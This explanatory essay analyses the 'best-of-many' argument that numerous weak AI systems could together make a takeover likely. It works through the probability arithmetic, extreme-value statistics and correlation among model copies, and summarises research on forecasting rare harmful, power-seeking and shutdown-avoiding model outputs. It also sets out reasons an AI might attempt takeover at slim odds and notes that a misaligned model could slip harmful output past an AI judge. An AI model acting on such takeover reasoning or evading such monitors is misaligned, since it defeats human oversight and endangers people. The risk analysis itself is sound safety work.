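# Best-of-many attempts: can numbers and luck bring about an AI catastrophe that no typical AI could?

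## What is the best-of-many argument about AI catastrophe?

The best-of-many argument holds that if many artificial intelligence (AI) systems each have a small chance of carrying out an act that ends in catastrophe, the chance that at least one succeeds can be large, even though the typical system fails. Writers on AI risk have mostly worried about a single system so capable that it would win reliably, but this argument requires only a large number of weaker systems, even if each is unlikely to succeed.

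In machine learning, a model is a large network of numbers that a developer sets by training and a computer runs to produce text, code or actions. Many copies of a model can run at once, and each running copy is called an instance. A base model is the trained network from which a developer makes copies and adjusted variants, so two products with different names may share a base model and most of its behavior. A draw is one chance at success, whether it comes from a different AI system, another copy of the same system, or another run.

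A decisive act is one that would cause an irreversible catastrophe if it succeeded once. The usual example is a takeover, in which AI systems kill humanity or permanently disempower it. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sets a fairly demanding standard for a takeover attempt. The AI must choose its plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help bring about a takeover, and it must have some realistic chance of success by its own reasonably accurate estimate. The essay allows the second condition to be relaxed, and the best-of-many argument requires relaxing it because it concerns attempts that nearly always fail.

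### The premises and the arithmetic

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many AI systems, or many instances of a few, will at some time be in a position to attempt a decisive act.
2. Enough of them will make the attempt, even at poor odds.
3. Each attempt has some chance of success, p, which may be tiny but is above zero.
4. The attempts are independent of one another, and a failed attempt leaves the odds of later ones as they were.
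5. One success is enough for the catastrophe.
6. So as the number of attempts, n, grows, the chance of catastrophe approaches certainty, however small p may be.

The mathematics takes three lines. An attempt with chance p of success has chance 1 − p of failure. Independent chances multiply, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, which gives

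P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1% and n = 100, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the chance of at least one success is about 63%. With p at one in a million and n at one million, the answer is again 63%. The repetition is no accident. For small p, (1 − p)^n is very nearly e^(−np), where e is the constant 2.718…, so the result depends almost entirely on the product np, the average number of successes to expect. Whenever np equals 1, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 1/e, or 63%. (It falls short of 100% because successes sometimes bunch: some sets of a hundred tries contain two or three, and others contain none.)

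| Number of attempts | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | practically certain | practically certain | 63% |

The table also shows how little the formula can forecast. Nobody knows p for an AI takeover to within a factor of a thousand, and a difference that large separates a negligible risk from a near certainty. The number n counts attempts, not AI systems, so if a million instances are running and one in ten thousand of them ever attempts a takeover, n is 100.

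An AI might attempt a takeover it expects to fail for at least two reasons. The first is rivalry, which Kaj Sotala (2018) describes in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. Suppose two AI systems could each take over if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the likelier it becomes that the other moves first, so each does best to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, gives a second reason that doesn't depend on rivals. An AI that maximises its expected payoff would accept a one-in-a-million chance if success meant controlling the galaxy. titotal doubts that such fanatical maximisers will exist, but thinks milder forms of the same motive could appear in many kinds of system. An AI might instead wait until it was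 nearly certain of success, but the argument fails at this step only if almost all AIs are that cautious.

### Many tries, or one exceptional system

People who argue from large numbers of AI systems often conflate two situations. In the first, many copies have the same small chance of succeeding at the same act, and one succeeds only through luck, such as a guard looking the other way or a software patch arriving a day late. If the world were rerun from the start, a different copy would succeed. In the second, the systems differ in ability, and the outcome depends on whether any of them is good enough. The same system would do best in a rerun.

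When the chances differ, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), with one factor for each system. Suppose that, of a thousand systems, 999 have a one-in-a-million chance and one has a 20% chance. The total is 20.1%, and the 999 weak systems contribute about a tenth of a percentage point. Switching off the one strong system would remove nearly all the danger. If all thousand had the same chance, switching off any one of them would remove about a thousandth of the danger. A defender should therefore look for the outlier in the first case, and reduce the number of tries or lower every system's odds in the second.

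The two situations also involve different kinds of AI population. Exact copies of one model have the same ability, so they can supply only repeated tries, which differ in the instructions each copy receives, the circumstances it meets and the randomness in how it picks its words and actions. Systems from separate developers can differ in ability. The gap between the most able system and the average then depends on how much ability varies and how many systems there are, and adding more systems often raises the maximum only slowly.

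Other arguments also involve large numbers of AIs but don't depend on luck. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* describes AI systems of roughly human ability that are collectively stronger than humans because they outnumber them, command more resources, and coordinate against them. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, separates that case from one in which AI systems seize power here and there without coordinating, perhaps without knowing of one another, until humans can no longer contain the combined result. Neither case needs a single lucky attempt to succeed, whereas the best-of-many argument needs one AI system, or one group acting together, to cause the whole catastrophe while all the others fail.

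### Why it comes up for a first takeover attempt

The best-of-many argument appeals to luck because an AI system could not learn to take over by practice. Developers usually make a system good at a task by running it through the task many times, scoring the results and adjusting the network towards whatever scored well. A plan for a takeover would have to forecast how people and governments respond, and might involve engineering that nobody has done before. As titotal points out, many of the unknowns could be resolved only by large-scale experiments, which risk exposing the plan.

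The usual worry about first attempts is about humans, not AIs. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the builders of superintelligent AI, who may get one chance to build it safely, with the engineers of space probes. One probe flew towards Mars for 330 days and went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess afterwards was that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Each probe is custom-built for a new mission, so something new can go wrong each time. But an AI planning its first takeover is in much the same position as the engineers, because its plan is also custom-built and untested.

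How bad that position is depends on how much the AI can rehearse in pieces. Carlsmith observes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by working up to them in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough. An AI could practise breaking into computers or persuading people this way, and both are plausible parts of a takeover. But it can't rehearse the whole sequence against a world that is fighting back.

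Even if practice cannot raise the chance of any one attempt much above zero, more attempts can still raise the chance that one of them works. No AI becomes more skilled in the process, and the one that succeeds may have no better plan than the rest. Carlsmith makes the same point from the defenders' side: if a failure must never happen, they have to avoid it on every try, not just the first. He also explains why this alone should not alarm anyone. Every sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the bottle might hold poison, but nobody minds because the chance is so small. For illustration, someone who drinks 30,000 bottles, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being deadly, runs a total risk of 0.003%. Whether the total risk is small depends on whether np, the number of attempts times the chance that each one succeeds, is small.

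### Who has used it

The idea of needing luck only once is older than the debate about AI. On 12 October 1984 the Irish Republican Army (IRA), a paramilitary group fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, England, during the Conservative Party conference. The bomb killed five people and injured more than 30, according to the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ, but its target, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, survived. In a statement later that morning, reported by TheJournal.ie, the IRA claimed responsibility and said it had been unlucky that day, but “we only have to be lucky once”, whereas Thatcher would “have to be lucky always”. Mac Eoin quotes the same words in *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton*, a retrospective in the republican newspaper *An Phoblacht*.

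The statement is about repeated tries by one organisation at one target, and it gives no numbers. At a 10% chance per attempt, seven attempts make success slightly more likely than not, which shows why the statement worked as a threat. It also relies on failure having no consequences for the attacker, which was untrue even in this case. The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* describes how the bomber hid the device in room 629 on a long timer, 24 days before it exploded, and how police work afterwards led to his arrest and imprisonment.

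Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that there are many kinds of path to disaster, any one of which would be enough. The title of this chapter, from Roman Yampolskiy's volume *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, is the main reason Sotala is the natural writer on AI to associate with the best-of-many argument, but his argument is different. It is disjunctive in the sense that it has the form "A or B or C". An AI might escape its developers, or they might release it to make money. It might be dangerous because of its skill in biological warfare, in hacking or in manipulating people. The formula for at least one success applies here too, with one factor per path, but a handful of paths is far fewer than a million draws. Five independent paths at 1% each give a 4.9% chance that at least one leads to disaster. Sotala is arguing against relying on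 a single scenario, as he had already done in blog posts. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, counts four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage over humans and stresses that one does not rule out another.

Sotala comes closest to the best-of-many argument in a different post of the same year, *AI risk model* (Sotala, 2016). He writes that even if no AI project is careless, containment becomes more likely to fail in at least one of them as the number of projects grows. An escaped AI has not yet taken over, so this covers an earlier step. His 2018 summary then sketches a scenario called "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which many not very capable systems turn on humanity despite knowing their odds are low, each reasoning that some rival may be stronger. They do catastrophic damage before people contain them, but none gets lucky and takes over.

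titotal takes the picture of many scheming AIs furthest, and comes out at nearly the opposite conclusion. The post imagines a thousand hostile AIs, each of which estimates how many years of preparation it needs for an 80% chance of victory. The estimates average ten years, which is correct, with a standard deviation of two. The first to attack is whichever AI has the lowest estimate, and in repeated simulations that attack comes most often after about 3.8 years, far too early. With ten AIs the figure is 7.5 years, and only with three does the first attack have a decent chance of being on time. A large population does produce an extreme here, but it is an extreme of overconfidence, and titotal expects its failure to put humans on their guard. These are toy models, as titotal says, and they track who strikes first without including the chance that a premature strike works by luck. That leaves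 the best-of-many argument standing, though with a good deal less comfort for the AIs.

### Four assumptions

The step from a small p to a large total depends on four assumptions, and each could fail without the others.

Multiplying the failure chances is valid only if the attempts are independent. If a hundred copies succeed or fail together, a 1% chance stays 1%. This happens easily when p reflects ignorance instead of luck. If someone gives a plan a 1% chance because it probably cannot work at all, trying it a hundred times does not raise that chance. Carlsmith describes a different kind of link, in which a war or a natural disaster gives many AIs a reason to strike at the same time. This affects when they try, and possibly their odds of success.

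The argument works only if each attempt has some chance of success. A one-in-a-billion chance is hard to tell from zero by observation, but over a billion independent attempts it gives a 63% chance of at least one success, while a zero chance still gives none. Whether an AI far below the ability a takeover requires has a tiny chance or none depends on the task. If the task consists of many hard steps in a row, such an AI may have almost no chance of succeeding by luck.

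The formula assumes that failed attempts don't lower the odds of later ones, as if nobody noticed the failures. If each failure halved the next attempt's chance of success, an endless series of attempts starting at 1% would have just under a 2% chance of ever succeeding. A failed attack could also lead to more attempts for a while, since titotal expects other AIs to rush to attack once they see a crackdown coming.

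The argument works only if one success is enough to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks people should work to make this false, by keeping the rest of the world, including other AI systems, strong enough that no single AI could take over if it tried. Suppose a catastrophe then required several successes close together. In a hundred independent tries with a 1% chance of success each, the chance of at least one success is 63%, but the chance of at least two is 26% and of at least three is 8%.

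## How far does the best of many draws exceed the average?

The chance p that one attempt succeeds is unknown, but we can model it by giving each draw a score, which can be a system's ability or how well one run goes, and assuming that a decisive act succeeds when the score clears a bar. At least one draw then succeeds exactly when the highest score clears the bar. How high that score is likely to be depends on the number of draws and the shape of the distribution they come from. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest or smallest of many draws, describes this relationship. Its basic results assume independent draws, and correlated draws behave like a smaller number of independent ones.

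### The distribution of a maximum

Let F(x) be the chance that a single draw scores x or lower. The highest of n draws scores x or lower only if all n of them do, and for independent draws that has probability F(x)^n. Hence

P(highest of n draws > x) = 1 − F(x)^n.

If p = 1 − F(x) is the chance that one draw scores above x, this is again 1 − (1 − p)^n. The highest of n draws therefore tends to be near the score that a single draw beats about one time in n. With a million draws, the highest score depends mostly on the top few millionths of the distribution.

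In the 1920s the mathematicians Maurice Fréchet, Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett worked out which shapes the distribution of a maximum can take, and Boris Gnedenko gave the general proof in 1943. Subtract one suitable number from the maximum and divide by another, both depending on n. If the result settles into a stable pattern as n grows, the pattern belongs to one of three families, though the theorem doesn't promise that it will settle. One formula covers all three:

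G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)).

The number ξ describes the distribution's tail, the part far above the average. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel distribution. Positive values give the Fréchet family, and negative values give the Weibull family.

The Gumbel family covers thin tails, such as that of the normal distribution (the bell curve), in which high scores become rare very quickly. If men average 175 cm in height, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 7 cm, the tallest of 1,000 men would average about 198 cm and the tallest of a million about 209 cm, so a thousand times as many men add only 11 cm. If AI ability has a tail like this, the best of a huge population is only modestly better than the best of a small one, and some bars are out of reach in practice. For example, it would take about 10^23 draws to have an even chance of clearing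 a bar ten standard deviations above the average.

The Fréchet family covers heavy tails, in which the chance of exceeding x falls only as a power of x. Wealth is the usual example. If it follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, doubling the threshold cuts the share of people above it to a quarter. The richest of 1,000 people would own on average 28 times the mean fortune, and the richest of a million about 890 times. If AI ability were distributed like this, one system could be far stronger than any released before it, so the record so far would be a poor guide to the next one.

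The Weibull family covers scores with a hard upper limit. If people arrive at random moments within an hour, the last of nine arrives on average six minutes before the hour ends, and the last of 59 one minute before. For AI systems, the limit might be on what any copy of a given base model knows or can do. More copies would bring the best of them closer to that limit, but none could clear a bar above it.

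Nobody knows which family AI ability belongs to, and there are arguments for more than one. An ability that adds up many small skills and accidents tends towards a normal distribution. If strengths instead multiply, each making the others more useful, the result is a log-normal distribution, which has a much longer upper tail. With a spread of one unit on the logarithmic scale, the best of a million log-normal draws is typically more than a hundred times the median. The log-normal is in the Gumbel family, so belonging to that family doesn't guarantee a modest maximum. Tests of ordinary systems can't show which distribution is right, because two distributions can agree almost everywhere and differ only in the top one in ten thousand. *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, a forum post that comes with a forecasting tool, allows for this by attaching Pareto tails to normal distributions.

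### The size of the maximum

The table gives the average of the highest draw for two distributions. The Pareto column is in multiples of the average draw because a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 has no finite standard deviation.

| Number of draws | Normal: standard deviations above the average | Approximation √(2 ln n) | Pareto, exponent 2: multiple of the average draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 2.8 |
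| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 89 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 890 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.09 | 6.44 | 28,000 |

In the normal column, each tenfold increase in draws adds less than the one before. Going from 10 draws to 100 adds almost a full standard deviation, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.61. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that the column works for any normal distribution once its values are multiplied by that distribution's standard deviation and added to its average.

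The approximation √(2 ln n) comes from the shape of the bell curve, whose height falls off as e^(−x²/2). Setting that equal to 1/n and solving for x gives √(2 ln n). Growth is slow because the logarithm flattens the effect of numbers and the square root flattens it again. But the approximation leaves out smaller terms and overshoots at every size in the table. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, urge statisticians to abandon it unless n is "fantastically large". They get much closer by using the score that a single draw beats with probability 0.56/n, which gives 3.86 for 10,000 draws against a true value of 3.85. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula suited to a calculator, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4, which matches the normal column to within 0.01 up to a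 million draws.

That paper's formula for the spread of the maximum shows another difference between thin and heavy tails. The standard deviation of the highest normal draw is about 0.59 for a set of ten and 0.25 for a set of a million, so the best of a million is quite predictable. The maximum of heavy-tailed draws never becomes predictable in this way. Under the Pareto distribution in the table, one large set in ten has a best draw more than two and a half times the median set's best.

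For heavy-tailed distributions, how fast the maximum grows depends on the tail exponent. In a simulation on R-bloggers (2012), the maximum of n draws grows roughly as the square root of n for a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, but only as log n for an exponential distribution. In a comparison hosted by San José State University, which uses a still heavier tail, the expected maximum rises almost in proportion to n. For the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with very long tails, DasGupta and colleagues show that the median of the highest draw is close to 0.46n, so ten times as many draws make that median about ten times as high.

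### More systems or better systems

The chance that at least one draw clears the bar reaches one half when n is about 0.69/p. For normal draws, that gives the following numbers.

| Height of the bar, in standard deviations above the average | Draws for an even chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 510 |
| 4 | 22,000 |
| 5 | 2.4 million |
| 6 | 700 million |

Suppose that success takes a score four standard deviations above the average. About one draw in 31,600 scores that high, so an even chance of at least one success takes about 22,000 draws. If every system improves by one standard deviation, the same score is only three standard deviations above the new average. One draw in 741 then reaches it, and an even chance takes about 510 draws. The improvement therefore has the same effect as taking about 43 times as many draws.

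It also takes more extra systems to match a given improvement in quality as the bar rises. Improving every system by one standard deviation has the same effect as running about 7 times as many when the bar starts at two standard deviations above the average, and about 290 times as many when it starts at six. When tails are thin and the bar is high, a developer that makes its model somewhat better can therefore add more to the danger than one that runs forty times as many copies of the old model. Likewise, security measures that raise the bar from four standard deviations to five cancel a 110-fold increase in the number of systems.

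Nobody has measured how much AI systems vary in their ability to take over, so the calculation can't show whether a new generation of models is half a standard deviation better or three. The size of a standard deviation also depends on what varies. Exact copies of one model differ only in their circumstances and luck. If those have little effect on the result, a threshold that looks modest on the scale of human differences could be dozens of standard deviations away for the copies.

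A wider spread can raise the best of many draws as much as a better average would. If the standard deviation doubles while the average stays the same, a bar that was four standard deviations above the average is now only two above it, and the number of draws needed for an even chance of clearing it falls from 22,000 to 30. A developer could widen the spread without improving its typical system, for instance by giving copies very different instructions and tools, some of which happen to suit the task.

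When the tail is heavy, better systems have less advantage over more systems, or none. Under the Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the number of draws needed grows with the square of the bar, so quadrupling the number of systems has the same effect as doubling every system's ability, however high the bar is. With an exponent of 1, doubling the number is enough. Doubling a model's ability may take a developer years of research, while running four times as many copies takes only more computers, so with tails this heavy, running more systems would often be the easier way to get a dangerous best draw.

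Even with thin tails, making more draws can be better than raising the average if the bar is low. When the bar is one standard deviation above the average, raising the average by one standard deviation saves only three draws. The cost of each route always matters too. An improvement equivalent to making 43 times as many draws is not worthwhile if it costs 100 times as much.

A defender would also have difficulty finding the strongest system before it acts. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* considers two imperfectly correlated abilities, such as height and skill at basketball. As the number of candidates grows, the best on one becomes less likely to be the best on the other. With ten AI systems, the one with the top score on a hacking test may well be the most dangerous. With ten thousand, the most dangerous is probably another high scorer, so a defender would have to watch a group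 of them.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Researchers have applied the theory to language models, AI systems that produce text, because developers test them on far fewer queries than the public later sends. A response that turns up once in a million queries will almost certainly not appear in a test of a thousand, but it will appear many times a day in a service that handles billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, uses the most extreme results of a small test to forecast those of a large deployment, with a technique called the Gumbel-tail method.

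1. For each test query, estimate its elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to that query shows the behaviour of interest. A single response shows only yes or no, but a query that the model nearly always refuses may still succeed once in 500 tries.
2. Turn each probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p). This stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so the scores have no ceiling.
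3. Assume that the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution. Far out in the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is then a straight line, aψ + b, with a below zero.
4. Fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test.
5. To forecast for n queries, find the score that only one query in n should beat. Setting aψ + b equal to log(1/n) gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and p = e^(−e^(−ψ)) turns it back into a probability.

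The straight line in the third step follows from the Gumbel formula. The chance of exceeding x is 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)), where μ and β set the distribution's position and width. For large x this is very nearly e^(−(x−μ)/β), whose logarithm is linear in x. The reason for choosing the Gumbel family is less rigorous. Jones and colleagues draw an analogy with training, in which the logarithm of a model's error falls linearly with the logarithm of the effort spent. They treat picking the worst of n queries as another kind of effort. The analogy makes the assumption plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from the tests.

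For the main tests, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues divided the queries into small evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They forecast results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, because a computer can calculate that directly from the model without sampling thousands of responses.

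The first forecast was of the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among all the deployment queries. The Gumbel-tail method came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when it extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. Its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, which implies that some of the misses were very large. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk, the worse mistake for safety, 72% of the time, against 34% for the Gumbel-tail method.

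The gap between the methods was wider for the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a fixed threshold. There the Gumbel-tail method was off by about 0.8 powers of ten and the simpler method by 3.3 to 4.0. The third forecast was of the aggregate risk, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the formula from the best-of-many argument with one factor per query. The Gumbel-tail method's average error was 1.3 powers of ten, against 2.5 for the simpler method. For outputs of this kind, the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high chance of working, because many small chances add up.

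In a test closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key information. The forecasts' average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten. In some cases, the worst test query had a less than even chance of working but the worst deployment query had a better than even chance. The forecasts were right about this change in 75% of those cases.

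They also looked at behaviour that involves no attacker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job. Some answers had the model seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 when no prompt in the test had pushed the probability above one half. The second case is the one that matters in practice, and the simpler method was only slightly worse there, at 0.18.

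One experiment tested whether a forecast could choose between more draws and better ones on a fixed budget. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote more effective attack queries than Claude 3.5 Haiku, but each query cost 10 to 100 times as much. The forecast had to predict which model would find the single most effective query. It was right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. Its accuracy was 79% where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. In one example with a tenfold price difference, the cheaper model was the right choice even though the more expensive model's best query improved faster as queries were added.

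### Rare outputs and unseen queries

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models with open weights. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The models' ranking also changed with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 samples per request.

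Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use a technique called importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They weaken the part of the model's internal activity associated with refusing, which produces an unsafe version that gives harmful answers far more often. They then sample from the unsafe version and weight each answer to correct for the change. If the unsafe version is a thousand times more likely than the original to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The corrected estimates match those from brute-force sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around one in ten thousand.

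Another model reworded each request 25 times, keeping the meaning and attempting no trickery, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. In one case with Phi-4, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand, so anyone who tested only the original wording would have judged the request safe.

To forecast the worst of n new queries, Angell and colleagues use 1 − F(x)^n directly, taking F from their estimates for the queries they tested. They tried this on 7,725 rewritten requests, using 30% as the test set and 70% as the simulated deployment, and the forecasts closely matched the results. This problem is much easier than the one Jones and colleagues tackled, because the deployment was little more than twice the size of the test set. The split was also random, so most deployment requests probably had close paraphrases in the test set. The method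 doesn't fit a tail, so it gives zero probability to anything worse than the worst query tested. Angell and colleagues suggest that its better estimates for single queries could be used in a method that does extrapolate.

### Why the forecasts don't reach a one-time act

Both methods start from a probability that someone can measure by repeating a query, but nobody can rerun a takeover attempt to see how often it works. If every test result is zero, there are no highest scores to fit a line through. A line fitted to a few small successes can help predict the effect of the next thousandfold increase in queries only if the circumstances stay the same. Jones and colleagues tested increases of up to a thousandfold and didn't study changes in the kind of query. A real opportunity for takeover would probably differ from anything in a test set, if only because people would be trying to stop the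 AI.

The two papers also score what a model writes or chooses, not what happens afterwards. By their measure, a model that gives out a dangerous recipe once in ten thousand answers succeeds as soon as the text appears, but a decisive act would have to keep working through many later steps. In addition, Angell and colleagues rely on a second AI model to judge which answers are harmful, and they warn that a capable enough misaligned system could get harmful behaviour past such a judge.

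The forecasts are more useful for estimating n, the number of attempts, than p. A developer could use them to estimate how many of a million copies given different instructions would choose to seek power when offered the chance, provided that the test made the chance realistic. The multiple-choice questions in the 2025 experiments were synthetic, and Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to them may not match what it does in more open situations.

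## What does correlation do to the number of independent draws?

The formulas so far assume independent draws, but copies of one AI model come from the same training and often run under the same instructions, so they tend to succeed and fail together. To correct for this, one can replace n with the effective number of independent draws, the smaller number that would give the same result as the correlated ones. That number depends on which result one wants. With the same strong correlation, a thousand copies can count as 1.4 independent draws for the average of their answers, 16 for the likely score of the best copy, and about 155 for the chance that at least one copy scores at least four standard deviations above the average.

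### What copies share and what differs

Suppose a safe opens with a random four-digit code and each copy of an AI model gets one guess. Each guess has a 0.01% chance of being right, since there are 10,000 codes. If 10,000 copies guess independently, the chance that at least one opens the safe is 63%. If they all guess the same code, the chance is 0.01%, and if each guesses a different code, one is certain to succeed. Each copy's chance of success (p) and the number of copies (n) are the same in all three cases, so p and n alone don't determine the chance that at least one copy succeeds.

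Copies of a model tend towards the same guess for several reasons. They have the same weights (the network's numbers), so they know the same facts and make the same mistakes. If a plan needs a fact that was missing from their training, they all fail. Separately trained models share less, but their training data overlap. Developers also adjust models towards the answers people prefer, and *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes copies converge on the same answers even when each chooses its words independently. Copies may also have the same prompt and tools, so one wrong instruction or broken program can stop them all. If copies talk to one another, they also influence each other's guesses.

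Copies still differ in their sampling (the random choice of words), their situation and their starting information, such as a useful document in one copy's files. Whether these differences matter depends on what the copies are attempting. If success depends on a guard's lapse and each copy faces a different guard, the attempts of identical copies can be close to independent. But if success requires solving a chemistry problem that the model can't solve, facing different guards doesn't help.

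This helps to explain why Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) state, in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, that independent sampling has zero correlation "by construction". They mean that the copies don't influence one another. For a given model and question, one copy's random choices give no information about another's. But if we don't know whether the model can answer the question, seeing one copy fail is a reason to expect the others to fail too, so their results are correlated.

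So there is a general way to handle copies that are alike. Fix everything they share, which gives each try the same chance p, and use the formula for independent tries. Then average over the values that p might have:

P(at least one success) = average of [1 − (1 − p)^n].

### The formula for averages

Leslie Kish set out the best-known effective number in 1965, for survey research. Patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another, so a hundred patients from one clinic reveal less about the country than a hundred from all over it. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that if a clinic's patients were all identical, there would be no reason to measure more than one.

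Suppose n draws each have variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). The average of m independent draws has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

m equals n when ρ = 0 and equals 1 when ρ = 1. For values of ρ in between, m rises towards a ceiling of 1/ρ as n grows. That ceiling is 100 draws at a correlation of 0.01, 10 at 0.1 and about 1.4 at 0.7.

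Even a small correlation can greatly reduce the effective number of independent draws when groups are large. In medical trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment, ρ is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between clinics. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that with ρ = 0.01 and 1,000 patients per clinic, the standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) is about 3.3 times what it would be for independent patients. Each clinic's 1,000 patients therefore provide about as much information as 91 independent patients.

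The ceiling also assumes that ρ stays constant as n grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna allow it to fall with the number of agents N, as cN^(−β). The ceiling is 1/c if β is zero, but if β is between zero and one, the effective number keeps rising, roughly as N^β/c. With c and β both at 0.5, a team of 10,000 counts as about 200 independent agents.

Begin and colleagues apply Kish's formula to AI agents in a prediction market, where traders bet on an outcome and the price serves as their pooled forecast. They measured a correlation of 0.70 among copies of one model. At that correlation, the formula counts both ten agents and a thousand agents as about 1.4 independent forecasters. The formula suits this purpose reasonably well because a market price is a kind of average. They treat the formula as a proxy and check it against the market's accuracy.

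The 1.4 does not apply to the best-of-many argument, where it would wrongly suggest that a thousand copies are hardly more dangerous than one. The formula holds for averages, in which the copies' individual luck cancels out, but a decisive act needs only one copy to be lucky.

### The highest of correlated scores

The simplest model of correlated scores is the one-factor normal model. Each copy's score is

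X = √ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · E,

where Z is the same for every copy and E is separate for each. Both are independent draws from a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1. Each copy's score then also has standard deviation 1, and any two copies have correlation ρ. Z might stand for how well the shared training suits the task, and E for each copy's own circumstances.

The expected maximum takes three steps.

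1. Z moves every score by the same amount, so it never changes which copy is highest.
2. Z is zero on average, so it adds nothing to the expected maximum.
3. What remains is the highest of n independent draws, scaled down by √(1 − ρ).

The expected maximum is therefore √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent draws. Owen and Steck (1962) showed in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* how to get the averages and variances of ranked scores at any ρ from those at ρ = 0.

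The best of 1,000 independent draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of ρ = 0.7, that average is multiplied by √(1 − ρ) = 0.548 and falls to 1.78, about the same as the best of 16 independent draws (1.77). The table repeats the calculation for other correlations.

| Correlation among 1,000 draws | Expected highest score | Independent draws with the same expected highest score | Averages formula |
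|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.08 | 570 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.71 | 180 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 56 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.78 | 16 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 4 | 1.1 |

The gap is widest at low correlations. At a correlation of 0.1, the averages formula reduces the number of independent draws by 99%, while the expected maximum falls by only 5%. That 5% drop is equivalent to losing 430 of the 1,000 draws, because the expected maximum of normal draws grows slowly with n.

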